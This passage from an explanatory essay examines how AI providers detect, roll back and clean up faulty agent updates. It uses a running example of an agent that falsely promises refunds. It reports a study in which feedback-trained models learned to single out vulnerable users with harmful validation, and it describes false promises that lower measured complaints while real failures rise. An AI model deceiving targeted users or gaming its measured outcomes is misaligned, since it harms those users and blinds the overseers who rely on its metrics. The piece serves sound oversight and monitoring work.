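False alarms are therefore manageable if one of the 50 groups matches the fault, but making sure that one does is harder. A provider probably knows each customer's size, industry and language, but it may not record whether a shop inspects returns before paying refunds. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each customer would define more than a million possible groups. The provider could search part of the data for what the failures have in common and then test the suspected group on the rest, which keeps the search from raising false alarms.

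Training on feedback can create a fault that affects a group nobody tracks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments that trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users rewarded harmful validation. Even when they were a small fraction of users, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and target them, while behaving normally with most others. This would barely raise the overall failure rate, and a provider is unlikely to group its users by how easily a chatbot can influence them.

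Testing an update on more tasks doesn't help if the fault improves the measured results. Suppose the provider counts a conversation as a failure when the buyer complains before it ends. A false promise of a refund prevents many of those complaints, so the measured failure rate at the affected shops might fall from 5% to 3% while the true rate rises to 30%. More data would only make the provider more confident that the update was an improvement.

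A better measurement would compare the promised date with the date the shop paid. The agent can't improve that result by reassuring the buyer, but the provider has to wait for it.

### When feedback arrives after the next update

Waiting for results conflicts with rapid updates. Cursor's five-hour cycle suits a coding agent that gets feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect users of future agents to return only every few hours or less often. If tasks take five days, a provider on a five-hour cycle could have released 24 more versions by the time a version's first results arrive.

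The first stage of a release should therefore last at least

time until the outcome is known + time to collect enough tasks

If refunds take five days and the new version handles 5,000 tasks a day, the provider would need about 11 days to detect the overall rise, with 5 days spent waiting for outcomes and 6.2 collecting enough data. Monitoring the affected group would cut data collection to 0.3 days, provided the first stage includes its normal share of such shops, but the provider would still have to wait five days for the outcomes.

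For large providers, the main obstacle is the wait for outcomes. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day and could collect 31,200 in each arm in less than a minute. A provider with 100,000 tasks a day would need about 15 hours, even if it split all its customers evenly between the two versions. It could not finish that comparison within a five-hour cycle, even if it knew each outcome immediately.

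Early results can also mislead because they include only the tasks that finished quickly, which are often the easy ones. A version that gets stuck more often could look better in its first hours, because stuck tasks take a long time to produce a result. The provider should compare tasks that started at the same time and count unfinished ones separately.

Frequent releases also cause more false alarms. A provider that releases every five hours makes about 1,750 comparisons a year. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the provider would get about 88 a year, or one every four days, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

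Slower releases, though, mean that more of the training data come from an older model. Jackson and colleagues say this raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. A provider could let a small group of customers use the newest version and supply fresh data, while everyone else stays on a version whose long tasks have finished. The training signal would then come from fewer customers, so it would be noisier and might miss some kinds of work.

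A provider can also use early signs in place of final outcomes. For example, it could check each promised refund date against the shop's written policy on the day the promise is made. This would catch the false promise in the refund example, but only because someone already knew which rule to check.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback stops a bad version from causing new failures, but it takes time. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

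Restoring the old model doesn't reverse what agents have already done. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible. Actions taken through another company's software may be reversible under some conditions. If 20 shops each have 25 extra failures a day and the provider needs five days to find the fault and roll back, 2,500 mistakes remain. Someone has to contact the buyers, and shops may have to honour promises they never meant to make.

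For such actions, the provider needs a check that works before the damage is done. Partnership on AI recommends automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and either stop it or call in a person. Because no single monitor catches everything, the group proposes checks before an action, during it and across several steps. Monitoring is most needed when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible or the agent has lasting memory. It can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with warnings or miss serious failures.

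Rolling back the model doesn't remove the records that the bad version saved. Suppose it stored "refunds arrive the same day" in a shared memory. The old model may retrieve that record and repeat the promise, even though its weights are sound. The provider has to restore the memory as well or delete what the bad version wrote. Restoring an old copy would also remove useful records from the same period. The provider can delete selectively only if each record is labeled with the version that wrote it, and later records may already repeat the error in different words. Cleaning records before storage reduces the number of bad entries but doesn't identify those that get through.

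Private adapters trained on the bad version's weights may not work with the restored weights, so the provider has to restore the matching adapters or retest the newer ones.

Later models can inherit the fault too, as GPT-5.5 inherited creature words from training data after OpenAI had removed the reward that encouraged them. Conversations with a bad version may enter the next round of training, where a false promise looks like a good example because the buyer was satisfied. The provider has to find and exclude those conversations. If it has already trained another model on them, it may have to retrain that model from an earlier point.

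Removing one customer's contribution could be a less drastic remedy. Wang's method uses participants' stored past changes to remove one participant's influence from a search ranking. Wang tested it by checking whether the effects of a deliberate attack disappeared. To use this method, the provider has to keep each customer's past changes and know whose contribution caused the fault. It helps little when the fault came from a preference that most customers share, because removing all their contributions would discard most of what the model had learned.
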